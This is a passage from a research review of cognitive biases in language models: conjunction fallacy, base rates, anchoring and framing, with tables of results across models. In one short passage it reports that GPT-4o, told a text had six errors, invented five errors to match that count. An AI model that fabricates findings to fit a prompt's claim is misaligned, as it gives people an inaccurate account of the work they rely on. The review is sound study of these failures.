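Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the full set of famous puzzles. All nine models that took the reworded test did better on it, though rewording should not have helped if they were simply unable to solve the easy versions. Most likely, the familiar text led the models to recall the familiar solution. The researchers also checked the answers for material carried over from the original puzzle and found some in 38 of o1's 97 answers. In 22 of those 38, o1 gave essentially the original solution and got the easy version wrong.

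Malek and colleagues chose the items in a way that exaggerates both gaps. They told the people who wrote the trivialised versions to check that large models still got them wrong, and to try again if not. They kept a reworded version only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. The comparison between models is more informative, and the gap narrows from 56 points for GPT-4o to 13 for o3. On the smaller set, o3 did slightly better on the trivialised versions than on the originals (75% against 73%), and it solved only about three more puzzles when they were reworded.

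### Probabilities for new characters

A model cannot rely on choosing the shorter option when it has to estimate the probability of each statement. Few researchers have tested models this way. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, reports that Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) did so with GPT-5 and found that 18.8% of its judgements broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's. GPT-5 did much better than people but still did not apply the rule consistently.

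Jhang's own study, from November 2026, covers newer models. It uses 20 new character sketches, each with a statement A that suits the character and a less likely statement B. Jhang asked the models to estimate the probability of A, of B, of both and of at least one, either in separate conversations or all in one reply, and then calculated P(A and B) − P(B). A positive result breaks the conjunction rule.

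One of the characters is Tomasz, who is 34 and spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and a field guide. He keeps a notebook of every bird species he has seen. Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that Tomasz is both a long-haul truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club, and it gave a probability of 2%. That is consistent as long as the model gives at least a 2% probability that he is a long-haul truck driver. A model that judged by resemblance might give a lower probability for truck driver alone, because only the birdwatching club fits his description.

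The table gives the average of P(A and B) − P(B) over the 20 sketches, in percentage points.

| Model | Asked separately | Asked together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | +0.1 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | −1.1 | −4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +9.6 | −7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | +13.0 | −2.8 |

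When asked about each statement in a separate conversation, the three commercial models showed no conjunction fallacy on average, but the two open models showed a large one. One of the open models, gpt-oss-120b, is a reasoning model, so training a model to reason before it answers does not by itself remove the error. Memory of the Linda problem is unlikely to explain the commercial models' results, because the sketches were new and each conversation included only one statement, with no second option to prompt recall of the problem.

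These averages are not comparable with GPT-5's 18.8%, because an average can hide individual errors. A model that overrated the conjunction by 2 points in five sketches and underrated it by 3 points in the other fifteen would average −1.75, despite breaking the rule a quarter of the time. Some of those errors might also be noise, since a model may give a slightly different number each time it gets the same question. Costello and Watts (2014) argued that such noise explains much of the bias in people's probability judgements. But noise would not easily explain an average of 10 or 13 points.

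Asking for all four numbers together brought every average below zero. Jhang points out that this changes two things at once, because the prompt shows that one statement contains another and the model produces the related numbers in a single reply. Either change could make the numbers more consistent, but neither applies when a user asks about one possibility at a time.

### What "bank teller" means

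Critics of the Linda problem have long objected that people may not be making an error. Seeing "bank teller" next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", people may reasonably take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The two options then don't overlap, and the second can be more probable. Others have suggested that people misunderstand the word "and". Tversky and Kahneman had already tested the first objection with an option stating that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement, and a small majority still made the error. That reading probably explains some of the usual result, but not all of it.

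Models learn from text written by people who talk this way, so the same doubt applies to their scores, especially on some of the generated problems. One of Jiang and colleagues' templates describes Michelle, who is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The options are that she would buy food at the grocery store, or that she would buy food there because of a reason that GPT-4 fills in, such as having nothing to eat at home. A reader could easily take this as a request for the better explanation. Some of GPT-4o's 360 or more failures may come from reading the problem that way, but a forced choice gives no way to tell.

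Jhang's separate questions avoid the problem. A model that sees only the statement about the truck has no reason to read it as "drives a truck and does not watch birds", so the excess in gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B looks like a real inconsistency. Asking the questions together invites that reading because the two statements appear side by side. If the models had adopted it, they should have rated the conjunction higher, but they rated it lower in all six set-ups. This is fairly good evidence that these models took the statements literally, at least when giving numbers. When the task is a choice between two options, a researcher who wants to score the logic can rule out the nonliteral reading by adding "whether or not" to the shorter one.

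### Base rates in tables and in stories

Jhang also tested base-rate neglect with 20 new scenarios. In one version, 1% of cases have some condition, and a test detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The probability that a flagged case has the condition is 0.9 / (0.9 + 9.9), or 8.3%. In all six set-ups, the models' answers were on average within 0.03 percentage points of the correct value. The scenarios were new, so the models must have applied a method to the numbers. They may well have learned that method from textbook problems like the one about the cabs, as students do.

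The models did much worse when the figures came in a story than when they came in a structured problem. Jhang wrote eight short narratives and gave them to five models, four of them with reasoning switched off. Those four were off by about 6 to 33 points on average, depending on the model and the answer scale. Qwen3-8B had been almost perfect on the structured problems, but was off by 37 points when it gave a single estimate out of 100 for the stories. Across all the answer formats on that scale, 14 of its 32 answers matched one of the percentages in the story, much as people answer 80% to the cab problem. Jhang warns that a match does not prove the model copied the figure.

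The story format may not be the only cause, because the structured prompts left room for calculation before the final line, while the story prompts asked for a direct estimate. In a later experiment on four models, three of them from this group, asking the models to write out the arithmetic cut the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8. The fifth model in the story test, gpt-oss-120b, did reason before answering, and its average error stayed below half a point in every format. The same model overrated conjunctions about new characters by almost ten points. It could combine probabilities correctly when the text supplied them, but the probabilities it estimated itself were inconsistent with each other.

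## Anchoring and framing in newer models, 2024–2026

Anchoring experiments also test estimates that a model has to come up with itself. In one common procedure, the researcher asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number and then asks for an estimate, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel. In another, the prompt mentions an irrelevant number just before the question, without asking for a comparison. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses both. One of its comparison questions is whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. One of its irrelevant-number prompts mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks how many kilograms a pelican weighs.

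Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with the anchoring index:

(median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 500 and 2,500 and the median estimates are 1,100 and 1,700, the anchoring index is 600 / 2,000 = 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

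If someone's answer is a weighted average of the anchor and their own estimate, the index is the anchor's weight. In the example, if a person would have said about 1,357 without an anchor and gives the anchor a weight of 0.3, they answer 1,100 after the low number and 1,700 after the high one.

### A hundred questions for eleven models

Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, draft most of their questions. People then looked up the answers and kept questions whose answers common models were unlikely to know. The final set has 60 comparison questions and 40 questions with an irrelevant number. The researchers asked most models each question 100 times in each condition and discarded the highest and lowest 15% of the answers.

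They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly (p < 0.05) and the index was above 0.4. For the other questions, the answers with and without the irrelevant number had to differ significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows five of the eleven models.

| Model | Average index, comparison questions | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
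|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

Huang and colleagues put the human index at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the three strongest models were anchored less than people usually are. They concluded that reasoning reduces anchoring without removing it. The comparison between models only weakly supports the claim that reasoning reduces anchoring. The percentages correspond to similar counts, with 27 anchored questions out of 99 for GPT-4o, 25 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 out of 100 for Qwen3, and these models differ in much more than whether they reason.

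The researchers also tried several remedies on two small models. In the most successful, they told the model to set a standard for its answer and then rethink the question. This cut the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama 3.1 8B but left Qwen2.5 7B at about 40%. Simply asking the models to think carefully made both slightly worse. Giving Llama relevant background knowledge raised its share to 50.5%, perhaps because the added text contained more numbers that could act as anchors.

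Huang and colleagues ignored the index's sign, so a model that moved away from the anchors could count as anchored, and they capped extreme values at 1. Both choices make the comparison with people rougher. When Jhang reused the 60 comparison questions, 19 were unsuitable for measuring error because they asked about things like preferences, bargaining or compensation, which have no factual answer.

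Looking only at final answers can also hide anchoring, because an anchor can affect a model without changing its most likely answer. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) examined the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers and found that anchors shifted the whole distribution. An earlier study found no anchoring in GPT-3, possibly because it looked only at the model's answers.

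### When the anchor is evidence

Moving an estimate towards an anchor is a mistake only if the anchor contains no useful information. A past share price or an expert's forecast usually contains some. A forecaster who trusts an expert as much as their own judgement should move halfway towards the expert's figure. That gives an anchoring index of 0.5, which is in the middle of the human range.

Lou and Sun (2026) used facts and expert opinions as hints. According to Jhang, they found that stronger GPT models still showed anchoring when the prompt told them to ignore the hint or to reason step by step. Moving towards an expert's opinion may be rational, but a model that still does so after being told to ignore it has not followed the instruction.

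Prices raise the same difficulty, since an opening offer is some evidence of what the other side will accept. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, found that reasoning models showed less anchoring in simulated price negotiations. In another pricing scenario, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) reports an anchoring index of 13% for GPT-4o and 6% for GPT-4.5. The other models it tested gave the same answer whatever the anchor.

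Some models follow a number much more closely when the prompt states it as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with known language errors. The prompt stated that a passage had "exactly" a certain number of errors, either two too many or two too few. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed their counts by 3.3 to 3.7 errors between the two prompts, or 82% to 94% of the four-error difference. The two Gemini models changed theirs by about 0.2 or less, but they reported too few errors under every prompt.

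When prompted to find six errors in one passage that had four, GPT-4o reported one real error and invented five. Yang points out that the experiment cannot separate anchoring from following instructions. Telling the model that a text has exactly six errors amounts to an instruction to find six, so the invented errors look more like compliance than a mistaken estimate.

Jhang's study separates information from irrelevant numbers more cleanly, by presenting the same anchors in two ways. It used 50 factual questions, with anchors set at the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other to a reliable reference source. Because the anchors differ from the truth by a ratio, Jhang calculated the index with logarithms:

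[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true value is 900, the anchors are 600 and 1,350. Qwen3-8B had an average index of about 0.95 for random anchors, which corresponds to estimates almost equal to the anchors, such as 620 and 1,335. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.04, which corresponds to a gap of about 3% between the two estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices.

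The answer format changed these results. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20.

Jhang made a similar comparison with everyday decisions, asking models how likely it was that one option was better for the person in the story. Labelling an option as the current arrangement or the default had little effect in several models when the prompt said the label was random. A recommendation from an adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances had a large effect. The difference in these models' answers is reasonable, because only the recommendation was evidence about which option was better.

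### Knowledge and confidence

A model that can already answer a question may score close to zero on anchoring even if it is poor at resisting irrelevant numbers. In a preliminary check, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. Thirty of the 50 questions came from Huang and colleagues, who had chosen facts that models were unlikely to have learned. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed the check, and neither showed a statistically reliable effect of random anchors. Their results are therefore better evidence of resistance than GPT-6.1 Sol's.

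Confidence may protect a model from anchoring more than accuracy does. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) describe an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It found that models could resist anchors when they were confident but wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Anchoring also depended on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A low anchoring index therefore does not show that a model's estimates are accurate, and teaching a model more facts may not help if it remains unsure of them.

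In the newer study, Owusu and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. They put a sentence before each question about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs.

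All four models shifted in the expected direction. The instruction-tuned Qwen model shifted the most, with its average estimate rising by 20% of the range of options after a high anchor. For a question with options from 15 to 49 days, that would be about seven days.

To find where the effect arises, the researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for the correct option and the anchor. They ranked the connections between the network's components by their estimated influence on that difference. Then they ran the control prompt, kept the activity in the top-ranked connections, and replaced all other activity with activity from the anchored prompt. If the difference returns to its control value, the retained connections account for the anchor's effect.

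Small sets of connections recovered most of the difference and worked much better than sets of whole components. About two thirds of the top-ranked connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a set found with one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other. This suggests that a model processes low and high anchors largely through the same connections.

The connections that carried the anchor's influence were less stable across training. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92% of the difference. The connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% when used in the base model. A fix made before post-training might therefore stop working afterwards. The location also varied between models, with more of the influence in Llama's early layers and in Qwen's middle to late layers.

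These results depend on the multiple-choice format. The instruction-tuned Qwen model shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions when given nine options, but on only 2% when given two.

### Risky choices and success rates

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of framing. Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a gamble as gains or losses. Attribute framing describes one property positively or negatively, for example by calling meat 75% lean or 25% fat.

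The classic example of risky-choice framing is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, published in 1981. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. One group chooses between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other group chooses between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. Both groups face the same choice, but 72% of the first group took the certain option and only 22% of the second did.

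The disease problem is probably about as contaminated as the Linda problem, because textbooks print both of its versions together, with the response percentages and an explanation of why the two are equivalent. The versions are also not fully equivalent, because a reader can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain option better than its counterpart in the other version. GPT-3's small framing effect appeared in gambles over money, where this reading is less natural. A better test would use new scenarios, state every outcome in full and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two choices.

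Jhang (2026) tested attribute framing with new problems that have a calculable answer. In each problem, 60% of cases belong to group A and 40% to group B. One version gives each group's success rate and the other gives its failure rate, but both ask for the overall probability of success. If the success rates are 60% for A and 25% for B, the answer is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 25% = 46%. The other version gives failure rates of 40% and 75%, so the overall failure rate is 54% and the probability of success is still 46%.

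Jhang gave three such pairs to five models and asked for answers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 7 or 0 to 23. The table shows the average gap between the two versions, converted to percentage points. The second column gives the results when the prompt told the model to write down a starting probability, a shift due to the evidence and a final estimate.

| Model | One direct estimate | Start, shift, final estimate |
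|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning model) | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.9 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.1 | 32.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 21.9 | 11.4 |

The structured prompt widened the gap in three of the four models that were not reasoning. It has the model write out the steps for updating a probability on new evidence, but these problems need a weighted average. Writing out the wrong intermediate steps can therefore increase a framing effect.

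The later experiment in which four models wrote out the arithmetic for base-rate problems also covered framing, where the average gap fell from 9.2 points to zero. Nearly all of the original gap came from Gemma 4. With direct answers, the four models' error on the framing problems averaged 7.89 points, for a total of about 31.6. Jhang reports that another prompt reduced Gemma's error on these problems by 31.5 points, so the other three models had almost no error to begin with, and therefore almost no framing gap.

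It is doubtful whether this is the same effect as in people. Someone who prefers the meat labelled 75% lean is responding to how the description sounds. A model that averages the failure rates without converting the result into a success rate would answer 54% instead of 46%, which produces a gap without any preference for positive wording. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out the arithmetic, which fits this explanation well.

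### One set of scenarios, different results

Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. Each of their decision scenarios has a control version and a version designed to trigger a bias. Two papers from 2026 reused the scenarios, but their results are hard to compare, partly because they used different scoring methods.

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used Malberg and colleagues' own score, which is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance. If the control answer is 40 points from the reference and the other answer is 20 points away, the score is 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which direction counts as biased. Distances of 20 and 10 give the same score, although the answer has moved only half as far. The average absolute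 score for nine biases ranged from 0.34 to 0.44 across eight models.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the average shift in points on a scale from 0 to 100, which was 2.7 for Qwen2.5-72B, 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Weerasekara and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a score of 0.37, which sounds much worse than a 2.7-point shift. The two papers sampled different scenarios, but the scoring alone could produce a large difference, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in one paper's average and add up in the other's.

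In *CogBias*, prompts meant to counteract bias greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in opinion questions, but lowered their accuracy on the judgement scenarios by 4.4 points. In a separate test of pairwise comparisons, the order of the two items changed GPT-4o-mini's choice in 30% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 66%. Researchers who do not vary the order of the options in a framing experiment could easily mistake this order effect for an effect of the wording.

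Weerasekara and colleagues also tested whether an earlier message from the user changes a model's bias. They compared prompts with no earlier message, a neutral one, and one that expressed a human bias. The biased message raised the average bias score in six of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.05. The neutral message raised it in seven models, by 0.02 to 0.09, and in most of these the biased message raised it less. Much of the increase therefore came from having any earlier message, biased or not. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell after either kind of message.

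A user message that showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, was no more likely to increase that bias in the models than to increase a different one. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, increased in all eight models. Anchoring hardly changed, so anchoring results from single prompts may carry over to conversations better than results for some other biases.
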